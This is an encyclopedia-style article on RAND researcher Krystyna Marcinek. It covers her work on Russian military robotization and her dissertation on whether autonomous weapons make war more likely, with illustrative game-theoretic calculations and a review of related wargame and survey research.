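# Krystyna Marcinek: career and research at RAND

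## From the Polish government to RAND's research staff

Krystyna Marcinek is a Polish policy researcher who writes about Russia and about how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) may affect war. She worked on Russian influence for the Polish government before she went to RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, and studied for a doctorate at its graduate school. She wrote her two main works while she was a student there. She and Eugeniu Han wrote *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (2023), about Russia's plans to replace soldiers with machines. Her dissertation, which RAND published as *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), examines whether weapons run by AI make governments more willing to fight.

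Marcinek studied Russia before she turned to military AI. In that field, she mostly studies what governments want from AI weapons, whether they can build them, and how having them might change a decision to use force.

### Education and government work in Poland

A short, undated profile of Marcinek by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory where she later held a post, outlines her early career. The laboratory wrote it while she was still a doctoral student, so it does not show where she works now.

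According to her profile, Marcinek holds an M.A. with honors in Russian, East European and Eurasian studies from Jagiellonian University in Kraków. It then lists analytical and advisory posts at several Polish government institutions, including the Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and the military. In those posts she worked mainly on Russian influence on the security of Poland and its region. The profile gives no years or job titles for any of this, so the order and length of the posts are unclear.

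Livermore listed her research interests as great power competition, robotic warfare and Russia's gray zone tactics. Gray zone tactics are hostile acts by a state, such as disinformation or sabotage, that stay below the level of open war. They are hard to answer because each act is usually too small to justify a military response, and the state behind it can often deny involvement. Her interest in these tactics follows directly from her work in Poland. Robotic warfare appears to be a newer interest.

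### RAND and its graduate school

RAND does research and analysis for government agencies, foundations and private firms. It publishes much of that work under its own name, with a notice that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

Marcinek studied at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which has since become the RAND School of Public Policy, though its doctorate still carries Frederick S. Pardee's name. RAND has had a graduate school since 1970. According to the school's *Public Policy Graduate Programs*, it is the only one in the United States within a policy research organization. It has campuses in Santa Monica, California, and in the Washington area. Marcinek's degrees there are in policy analysis, roughly the study of how to compare a government's options and work out what each would lead to. By the time of the Livermore profile, she had the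 M.Phil. and was working toward the Ph.D.

Besides taking classes, students at the school work on RAND's client-funded projects through a program called On-the-Job Training. Jeanne S. Ringel, a senior economist at RAND, directs the program, according to her RAND profile. Students doing this work have the job title of assistant policy researcher, which was Marcinek's title on the Livermore page.

Assistant policy researchers at RAND are sometimes more senior than their title suggests. Marvin Eric Polk, a current doctoral student who holds the title, is also an active-duty Army officer with more than 19 years of military experience, according to his RAND profile. Marcinek likewise came to RAND after a career in government.

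"Associate policy researcher" is a research staff job at RAND, unlike "assistant policy researcher," which is a title for students. Linnea Warren May, for example, is listed as an associate policy researcher in a profile by the Michigan Retirement and Disability Research Center, which describes her research experience and doesn't mention student status. Marcinek's title on the Livermore page includes "assistant," which means she was a student at the time. It doesn't show what post she took after her doctorate.

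### Detecting information campaigns on social media

The earliest of her RAND publications considered here is *Detecting Malign or Subversive Information Efforts over Social Media*, a report on disinformation by William Marcellino, Marcinek, Stephanie Pezard and Miriam Matthews. RAND published it on April 30, 2020, so Marcinek was at RAND by that spring at the latest, more than three years before she submitted her dissertation.

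The report addresses a problem of timing. Much work against disinformation targets individual parts of a campaign, such as a false story or a compromised account. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy, in its notice of the report, pointed out that these parts are small pieces of much larger efforts and take time to uncover. An investigator can prove that an account was fake and still know little about the campaign that used it, and by then the campaign may have reached its audience.

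Marcinek and her co-authors therefore looked at methods for spotting such efforts while they are still under way. The subtitle calls these methods "scalable analytics for early warning". "Scalable" means that they can analyze far more material than a team of people could read. The case study was the 2018 World Cup, which Russia hosted. A tournament is a sensible choice because it has fixed dates and people in many countries post about it at once. RAND recommended the work to the US government, to researchers who wanted to move beyond detecting such efforts after the fact, and to social media companies that wanted to keep hostile actors from exploiting their platforms.

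The case study covers only one tournament, however, so it is better read as a demonstration of the early-warning method than as a measure of its reliability. Measuring how often the method detects campaigns and how often it raises false alarms would take many events, including some with no campaign.

Of her publications, the one on hostile influence short of war is closest to her work in Poland.

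### Livermore and the turn to robotic weapons

At some point during her doctoral studies, Marcinek also became a research associate at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research. A private company runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. She held this post alongside her studies and her job at RAND.

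Her project there was a game-theoretic model of how unmanned military technologies, including autonomous weapons systems, affect the likelihood that states will use force against each other. In such a model, the researcher specifies the players, their choices and what each stands to gain or lose from every outcome, then works out what the players would do if each expected the others to pursue their own interests. The researcher can then change one assumption, such as how much each side would lose by fighting, to see whether war becomes more or less attractive within the model. Her dissertation uses the same method to study the same subject.

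The project description uses two terms that are easy to confuse. An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or software does. An autonomous weapons system is a military robot controlled by AI algorithms that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. A drone that a pilot flies over a video link is unmanned but not autonomous, because the pilot chooses what to hit. If software on the same drone finds the target and fires, the drone is both unmanned and autonomous.

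"Military robot" is a broader term than either. *Great Powers' Military Robotics* applies it to systems that carry out automated, automatic or autonomous actions based on algorithms, a definition that covers many machines that never fire a weapon.

People disagree about where autonomy begins. One common approach is to classify weapons by how much control a person keeps, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes a three-part scale from the campaign group Human Rights Watch that does this. With a human "in the loop", people select the targets and decide to engage them. With a human "on the loop", the robot does both, while a person watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", the robot does both without human involvement.

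The summary of Marcinek's dissertation has a shorter definition, "military robots controlled by AI algorithms", which depends on what controls the machine and doesn't specify the human's role. A robot that navigates and identifies targets by AI but needs permission for every shot would fit this definition, even though it has a human in the loop on the Human Rights Watch scale. The fuller definition given above excludes that robot but includes a weapon that can fire without a person's approval, even if a person could stop it. According to the 2018 article, failure to settle such definitions would lead to bad policy and bad strategy. Without a shared definition, two people debating whether these weapons make war more likely could be arguing about different machines.

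Marcinek's report with Han came out on March 13, 2023, and she submitted her dissertation that August, so the two projects probably overlapped. The dissertation was published on July 9, 2026, almost three years after she submitted it. RAND puts its research reports through peer review, while a faculty committee at the school supervises and approves each dissertation. Marcinek wrote the 2020 report with Marcellino, Pezard and Matthews, and the 2023 report with Han alone.

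## Russia's plan to replace soldiers with robots: the 2023 report

*Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* is subtitled *Robotization of the Armed Forces*. Robotization is the Russian military's term for bringing drones, ground robots and AI into its forces on a large scale. Marcinek and Han began the work before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and published it about a year after the invasion began. By then the Russian army had performed badly, and new sanctions had reduced its supply of foreign technology. Marcinek and Han expected Moscow to drop some modernization programs but saw reasons it might keep robotization.

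They asked why Russia wants military robots and AI, how much autonomy its military would give the machines, and whether it would use them to replace soldiers or to assist them. They also asked whether Moscow has delivered, or could deliver, on its plans.

To answer these questions, they studied Russian scientific articles and official documents on technology and robotics, according to Re: Russia's review *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), published two weeks after the report. They also had to explain how Russian military writers use their terms, because even a fluent reader of Russian might misunderstand them, according to Elhefnawy's blog review *The Russian Armed Forces' Robotization Aspirations* (2023). Sources like these are better evidence of what officers and officials want than of what they can build. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024)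 notes that the Defense Ministry's main robotics program, launched in 2014, is classified.

### Cheap robots against expensive weapons

An asymmetric response counters an opponent's expensive weapons with cheaper means that make them uneconomic, instead of matching those weapons. In air defense, for example, if each missile costs many times as much as the drone it destroys, the defender can hit every drone and still run out of missiles or money first. Some Russian strategists had long favored this approach because matching American weapons one for one would mean an arms race against a much richer opponent. Marcinek and Han saw what seemed to be a growing consensus in Russia that AI and robotics could provide such a response.

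The 2008 war with Georgia gave Russia a practical reason to pursue military robotics. Russia had a single Soviet-era drone system, while Georgia had 40 Israeli-made drones, according to Re: Russia. The Defense Ministry spent 5 billion rubles on Russian designs that failed to meet its standards, and in 2009 it bought drones from Israel. In the 2010s it set up a robotics commission, a test center and a development program running to 2025. Russian planners wanted robotic systems to make up 30 percent of the country's weapons by then.

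Russian troops had fought poorly and with low morale in Ukraine, and heavy casualties are politically damaging, so Marcinek and Han suggested that Moscow might also turn to robots to depend less on soldiers. That goal may require different machines from those that save money. A cheap drone that wears down an enemy's air defenses may still need a crew, while a robot that does an infantryman's job has to be very capable and is probably expensive.

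It is less clear how far Russian officers connect AI with asymmetry. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) analyzed Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024. They cite the RAND report and nine other works as existing research on Chinese and Russian thinking about military AI. They count robotization and asymmetry among the core assumptions of Russian military thought, but found that Russian authors don't often explicitly link AI to an asymmetric response. Those authors mostly imply the link, for example by describing AI as a way to get breakthrough capabilities from a relatively small investment. The idea in the RAND report's title may therefore owe something to Western analysts' interpretation, although it is a plausible reading.

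### Replacing soldiers and trusting machines

An army can use robots to assist soldiers, for example by carrying a squad's ammunition, or to replace them. Marcinek and Han concluded that the Russian military wants robots mainly to replace soldiers, in many combat, reconnaissance and support roles. They contrasted this with the American approach, which puts more weight on assisting soldiers.

The 2023 report was more cautious about autonomy, saying that Russian leaders "might endorse fully autonomous systems" if such systems become technologically feasible. Russian statements from the period were mixed. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* cites a 2020 remark that military robots would eventually replace human fighters, made by the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the American defense research agency DARPA. Samuel Bendett,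 who wrote the CNAS study, found that in Russian military thinking, humans would stay firmly in the loop in the near term and machines would take over only in the long term.

Re: Russia also highlights the report's point that Russian research on these weapons, unlike American research, has no explicit goal of reducing civilian casualties, although Russian researchers assume that AI could get better at telling civilian targets from military ones. Russia also uses its combat deployments to test new systems, and the wish to test them could become a reason to enter a conflict. That worry is close to the subject of Marcinek's dissertation.

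### Why the plans fell behind

In 2023, Russia's plans for military robots far exceeded what its hardware could do. Russia lagged behind the United States, Israel, China and others, and its first armed drone had entered service only in late 2020. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (European Security & Defence, 2024) reports that planners wanted ground robots to replace soldiers on dangerous missions, but all the ones the army tested between 2016 and 2021 needed an operator fairly close by. According to War on the Rocks, Russia's unmanned systems performed rather poorly in the first two months of the invasion of Ukraine.

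Marcinek and Han thought Russia could reach its 30 percent target only on paper. According to Re: Russia, they found that official documents applied terms such as "robotic systems" and "artificial intelligence" to equipment that merely automated a manual task. Russian researchers complained that robots often broke down, performed worse than human-operated systems and cost too much for mass use. Most Russian designs imitated Western models, and up to 80 percent of their components came from abroad.

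Whether Russia could catch up depended on its innovation system, meaning how private firms, universities, defense companies and the armed forces work together to turn research into weapons. Marcinek and Han considered the system's inputs (such as skilled people and electronic parts), the networks connecting these organizations, and the institutional environment they work in.

They found problems in all of these. The number of scientists leaving the country rose from 14,000 in 2012 to 70,000 in 2021, according to figures in Re: Russia's review. Much of Russia's robotics research had come from cooperation with Western universities, and that cooperation stopped after the invasion. Russian universities had little contact with the private firms where AI was advancing fastest. Corruption was a problem throughout, and money was short. Chatham House describes a state foundation for military research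 that began with about $70 million a year for 40 to 50 projects, or roughly $1.5 million each.

Russia also had some advantages. More than a third of its students graduate in science, engineering or mathematics, compared with 18 percent in the United States. Foreign visa restrictions might keep young engineers at home, and the state had experience of industrial espionage and covert supply networks from Soviet times. Marcinek and Han therefore allowed for "pockets of excellence" in AI and robotics, though they expected sanctions to reduce the inputs and thought the networks and institutions would probably stay weak.

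### What the report recommended

If skilled people are scarce in Russia, Western governments can worsen the shortage by making it easier for them to emigrate. RAND's summary of the report recommends immigration policies "to prevent brain drain", which looks like a mistake, because emigration weakens Russia. Re: Russia describes the proposal as encouraging more emigration.

Electronic parts are the other scarce input, so Marcinek and Han called for stricter enforcement of export controls, including action against resale through China and Southeast Asia. They aimed to limit "qualitatively new capabilities" rather than stop every Russian drone. Since tighter controls give Russia more reason to steal or smuggle what it can't buy, they also wanted American intelligence agencies to study how the Soviet Union had acquired technology.

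Marcinek and Han advised sharing counter-drone capabilities as a hedge in case Russia made a breakthrough anyway. A new weapon is most useful against an opponent with no defense against it, so if the United States shares defenses with likely targets in advance, Russia has fewer opportunities to use the weapon. They also recommended more research on where Russia might see such opportunities.

### Cheap drones from outside the defense industry

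Russia has since mass-produced cheap drones. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) cites an Institute for the Study of War estimate that Russia made as many as 2 million small tactical drones in 2025, with the help of Chinese components and intellectual property.

The Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone built from foam and plywood, cost about $300 at first, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

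Marcinek and Han were therefore right to take the idea of cheap robotic force seriously. But these figures compare one Russian weapon with another, so they don't show that the drones have made Western weapons uneconomic. Showing that would require comparing the cost of Russian drones with the cost of stopping them and of the damage they do.

It is impossible to tell whether Russia met the 30 percent target without knowing what its planners meant to count. Russia may well have passed 30 percent if a plywood drone counts as much as a tank, but it might not have come close if equipment is weighted by value.

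Marcinek and Han were less accurate about networks and institutions. Volunteer engineers working in garages developed the Molniya, and the government paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective in combat. Training developed similarly. Bondar describes Project Archangel, a volunteer network founded in 2022 that opened drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. In August 2024 the Defense Ministry set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training center partly modeled on such projects, and in 2025 it made unmanned systems a separate branch of the armed forces.

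The report's criticisms fit Russia's established defense companies better. Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, had promoted plans for drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had ever fielded one. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Orions. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

The U.S. Army paper, by contrast, says that Russian military culture resists innovation from below. It is a short overview and cites a single news article, from February 2025, for this part of its argument. Bondar's account deserves more weight here because she followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian military personnel. The two accounts may also differ partly because of timing, since Bondar describes formal institutions that were slow to adapt at first and later copied the volunteers.

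### Autonomy in the field

The forecast about full autonomy has held up well. Bondar judges that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, an attack drone called the V2U. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile phone networks, which suggests some contact with an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so they had no control signal to jam. Without such a link, a drone has to find and choose its targets with its own sensors and computer, which makes it a fully autonomous weapon.

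The best-known V2U incident is weaker evidence than the absence of any link in the later drones. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then made a coordinated attack. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones made decisions as a group. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so it is hard to rule out human involvement.

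Most Russian drones are less independent than this. The Molniya's operator chooses and locks onto a target, then software steers the last part of the flight, even if the signal is lost. The Lancet's maker has claimed more advanced AI guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike on a sea drone thought a person was probably steering to the end.

Marcinek and Han wrote about what Russia's leaders would endorse, which can differ from what its engineers manage to field. Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite civilian casualties, and Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. Together, these facts suggest that the leadership accepts such weapons, at least in this war.

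### Soldiers are still at the front

In September 2025, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov said that unmanned systems carried out up to 80 percent of the Russian army's fire missions in Ukraine (China Daily, 2025). That is his own claim, but it fits the estimate in Kirichenko (2025) that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties in the war.

Unmanned systems have not made soldiers unnecessary for Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia used far more of these systems in 2023, the second year of the war, but that its way of fighting still led to heavy manpower losses. More recently, Bondar cites reports that some contract soldiers get only three weeks of training before they go to the front. Drones also require staff, and Russian planners expect the country to need nearly 1 million drone specialists by 2030 across civilian and military work, most of them operators, technicians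 and similar staff.

Ground robots are the more direct test of whether machines can replace soldiers, because holding a position and carrying supplies under fire are infantry jobs. Several of the pre-war models, including the heavily armed Uran-9, have disappeared from view, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026). A newer generation has followed, and the Ukrainian research center StateWatch has counted at least 20 types at the front, according to Khomenko's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots*.

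The most widely used of them, the Kuryer, can carry 200 kilograms, and a person steers it from 3 to 10 kilometers away, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. At least 50 were in the combat zone by late 2024, very few for a war of this size. Serial production of three models has begun, so the number may grow quickly. So far, Marcinek and Han seem right about what the Russian military wants, but the military has not achieved it. Drones have taken over many of the army's attacks, but it still needs large numbers of soldiers.

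### Foreign chips and help from China

Sanctions have hurt Russia's large-scale computing more than its drones. RFE/RL (2025) reported in February that Chinese and Indian companies were wary of selling Russia graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, because they feared sanctions themselves. Russia had to fall back on slow, small-scale unofficial imports through countries such as Kazakhstan. The government aims to increase computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, by 2030. Developers get around part of the problem by adapting free Western and Chinese models instead of training their own from scratch.

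A drone needs far less computing power. The V2U runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module mounted on a Chinese circuit board. Bondar examined 705 components that could support AI in Russian drones, using a database that Ukrainian military intelligence compiled from recovered weapons. American companies made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the components.

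That low figure reflects where the manufacturers have their headquarters, not who sold the parts to Russia, so it can understate China's role. Bondar found that China has become the main route by which Western chips reach Russia. China also supplies motors and batteries for the V2U. In January 2025 President Vladimir Putin told the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which plays a central role in Russian AI, to work more closely with Chinese partners. Russia has now both sought collaboration with China and used covert supply chains, as Marcinek and Han had said it might.

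This record makes their advice on export controls look sensible but hard to carry out. The V2U is the kind of new capability they wanted the controls to prevent, and it depends on an American module. This case doesn't show what stricter enforcement would have achieved. Small commercial chips are much harder to track than the large servers that train AI models.

The effect of emigration is harder to judge. The U.S. Army paper lists the departure of many IT workers as one reason Russian AI lags. The Russian government plans to raise the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500 by 2030, but many of those students have yet to graduate, and some may leave the country when they do.

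## Do robotic weapons make war more likely? The dissertation of 2023, published in 2026

Scholars had argued for years that drones may lead governments to fight more often, because a government that can send machines instead of soldiers has less to lose. In *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, Marcinek examined this argument for autonomous weapons systems. She looked at whether a major power attacks a third country that another major power might defend, a much bigger decision than a drone strike.

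Angela O'Mahony chaired the dissertation's faculty committee, and Todd C. Helmus and Justin Grana were the other members. According to RAND's summary, Marcinek developed a framework for decisions about using force, built a game-theoretic model based on it, and studied what might change Russian public support for a military intervention.

### How a new weapon changes the decision

The framework covers the "decision space" for the use of force, roughly the options leaders have and what they expect from each. A new weapon can change those expectations even if the leaders' aims stay the same. For example, a government may have wanted a neighbor's territory for decades and held back only because it expected to lose, or to win only with unacceptable losses.

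Marcinek's model puts two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In her conclusions, the potential attacker is a US competitor, and the United States must persuade it that an attack would fail or not be worth the losses. She found that advances in autonomous weapons systems may make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits.

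The political benefits are the least obvious of these, because people who write about such weapons more often discuss what leaders stand to lose politically by using force. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, for example, argues that autonomous weapons reduce the lives, money and equipment lost when force is used, as well as the political damage to the leaders who choose it. A political benefit would be something a leader gains from fighting, such as prestige from a quick victory with few deaths.

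This simple example, which is not Marcinek's model, illustrates how each change could affect an attacker's decision. Suppose the attacker values the third country at 100, has a 40 percent chance of winning it and suffers losses worth 45 from fighting, whether or not it wins. The table compares that starting point with three separate changes.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost of war | Result |
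|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 45 | −5 |
| War becomes cheaper | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 35 | +5 |
| Chance of winning rises to 50 percent | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Fighting brings a political benefit of 10 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 45 | +5 |

Any one of these changes makes the attack worthwhile, but only because the attacker was already close to attacking. If the war had originally cost 90, all three changes together would still leave the attacker 20 worse off. Marcinek concludes that none of the effects is guaranteed and that each would only "marginally incentivize" America's competitors to use force. Governments also choose war without good robots, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed.

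### Making a promise of help believable

An attacker also has to guess whether anyone will defend the third country. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of winning if the United States stays out and a 30 percent chance if the United States steps in, and fighting still reduces its payoff by 45. An attack is then worth +5 without intervention and −15 with it. If the attacker thinks the probability of intervention is *q*, the attack is worth 5 − 20*q* on average, which is negative once *q* is above 25 percent.

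In this example, *q* is the credibility of commitment, or how strongly an opponent believes that a state will keep its promise to defend another. Marcinek advised the United States to increase that credibility with technology that improves its chances of success and lowers its mobilization costs, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. Mobilization costs are what a state pays to get its forces ready and into position, for example by calling up reservists or shipping tanks across an ocean.

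Improving the United States' chance of success helps deter an attack in two ways. If American robots cut the attacker's chance of winning a war in which the United States intervenes from 30 to 20 percent, the attack stops being worthwhile once intervention is about 17 percent likely, instead of 25 percent. Intervention would also achieve more, so the United States would have a stronger reason to intervene and the attacker a stronger reason to expect it.

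Cheaper fighting would make the United States more willing to intervene too, so it is less clear why Marcinek ranked it lower. One plausible reason is that technology spreads. When both sides get better weapons, the effects on their chances of winning tend to cancel out, because one side's chance can rise only if the other's falls, but war can become cheaper for both at once. If the attacker's cost in the example fell from 45 to 35, intervention would have to be more than 75 percent likely to deter it.

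The United States would pay for mobilization as soon as it responded to a threat, even if the attacker then backed down, but it would pay for fighting only if a war followed. If mobilization makes the attacker back down half the time, cutting the cost of mobilization by 10 saves 10 each time the United States responds, while cutting the cost of fighting by 10 saves only 5 on average. Cheaper mobilization therefore does more to make a response worthwhile than an equal cut in the cost of fighting.

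An expensive deployment can convince an opponent that a government is willing to fight, because a half-hearted government wouldn't pay for it. If deployments become cheap, the United States can respond to more threats, but each response is weaker evidence that it would fight.

### Russian opinion on sending robots

Marcinek studied Russian support for a military intervention with a survey experiment, in which she gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same scenario and compared their answers. According to RAND, robotic technology had no significant effect on support in her scenario, while moral arguments had the most influence.

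This result gives little support to the idea that robots benefit leaders politically through public approval. If Russians had been reluctant to back the intervention mainly because they feared losing soldiers, robots should have made it more popular. A leader could still benefit in other ways, such as gaining prestige abroad or support from the armed forces.

The finding is compatible with Marcinek and Han's suggestion that Moscow might want robots because heavy casualties are politically damaging. People judging a hypothetical intervention haven't lost anyone in it. Casualties may have little effect on support for a war at the start but much more after a year of deaths.

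American studies have found more of an effect. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which Americans were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Those studies were about drones, not necessarily autonomous weapons, so their results don't directly conflict with Marcinek's. Experiments on autonomous weapons have relied almost entirely on American respondents, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study from February 2026. They have also often used terrorist targets, which may inflate approval. Marcinek's Russian evidence is therefore useful, even though it comes from a single scenario.

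"No significant effect" means she could not distinguish any difference from chance, so a small effect is still possible. Russians may also hide their opposition to a war, since the state punishes criticism of its military. This would distort a comparison between groups less than a measure of overall support, because every group has the same reason to be careful. But if fear leads nearly everyone to express support, robots could increase that support only slightly.

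Russian leaders can start a war without majority support, so even a perfect survey of the Russian public would not show what the Kremlin would do. Marcinek's results are better evidence of how a government might win public support for an intervention than of whether it would order one.

### Cheaper wars may last longer

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, reached a similar conclusion about the cost of war through a different argument. Most wars end in a settlement, so both sides would usually do better to agree on it without fighting. One reason they fail to do so is that each is unsure how strong the other is and how much it would sacrifice, and both have reasons to bluff. Fighting gradually reduces this uncertainty.

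A battle between robots shows which side has the better robots, but it reveals much less about what either government would sacrifice. Gartzke therefore expects automation to make conflict more frequent but less decisive. The losing side can build more robots instead of giving in. To force a settlement, the winner has to threaten something its opponent values more, so Gartzke expects attacks to shift toward factories and civilians. A weaker side without robots has the same incentive, because destroying a rich country's machines may not persuade its government to back down, whereas 18 American casualties were enough to persuade President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu, Somalia.

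If Gartzke is right, leaders could badly underestimate what a robotic war would cost. In the earlier illustration, the attacker knew the cost of war in advance. But a war that is expected to cost 35 could cost far more than 45 if it drags on and reaches the attacker's cities. Leaders who foresaw this would be more cautious, but others might start a war they would later regret.

Gartzke's argument is less definite about the total number of wars than his main conclusion suggests, because he also writes that automation may mostly move conflict from place to place. Where one side has an obvious advantage, the weaker side may give in without a fight, while stronger states may start using force over issues that once seemed too minor. His argument was theoretical because he had no war without human combatants to study. The war in Ukraine isn't a clean test either, because both armies still depend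 on soldiers.

His point about sacrifice also complicates Marcinek's advice, because a country that defends an ally only with machines may seem not to care enough to risk anything else.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that drones lead states to use force more often but make each confrontation less likely to escalate, and introduces the argument with two incidents. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, launched airstrikes on a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions.

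Two real incidents always differ in more than one way, so Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames in which only the aircraft changed. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

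Lin-Greenberg reports that all three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. The discussions also differed in tone. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) quotes one participant joking about the drone, "Where do you bury the survivors?" and another, who had lost a crew, saying, "The gloves are off!"

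This pattern probably wasn't luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever aircraft they had, the chance that those were the three with a crewed plane would be 1 in 35. But seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and nobody played Katunia, so the games couldn't show how a longer exchange might develop. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with military officers, which supported the result.

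Lin-Greenberg's findings are compatible with Marcinek's because starting a conflict and escalating one are different decisions. His 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely to turn into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed systems. But according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he also warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders who see drones as a low-cost option may get into more confrontations.

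In 2025, for example, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. The drone flights are closer to gray zone tactics than to the war in Marcinek's model. An invasion threatens a whole population even if every attacker is a machine, so states may not respond to one with the restraint they show after losing a drone.

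That restraint could even weaken deterrence. If the United States replaced troops stationed in an allied country with robots, an attacker might expect a milder response to destroying the robots. Suppose this lowered the expected chance of American intervention from 40 to 20 percent in the earlier example. The value of an attack would rise from −3 to +1, even if the robots fought as well as the troops they replaced.

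### Signals and accidents at machine speed

A wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, gives some support to this concern. They concluded that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones. They also found that other countries may not see a switch to unmanned systems as a weaker security commitment. Both can be true because an ally may trust that the United States still intends to help, even if an attacker is less afraid to destroy unmanned American equipment.

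The players also signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that lets its weapons fire without human approval has less time to back down, which may make its threat more believable but also more dangerous.

In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and her colleagues also warned that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Marcinek's three mechanisms all make war more attractive to a government deciding whether to fight, whereas two autonomous systems could begin exchanging fire before either government had decided to.

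Lin-Greenberg's evidence is less helpful here because the drones he studied were mostly remotely piloted, with a person deciding what to do after an attack. He told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy was still an open question.

Some researchers are more optimistic about AI as a whole. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes a July 2025 RAND study's assessment that AI's "net effect may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability". That assessment covers much more than weapons, so it doesn't contradict Marcinek's finding that autonomous weapons systems could slightly increase a competitor's incentive to attack.
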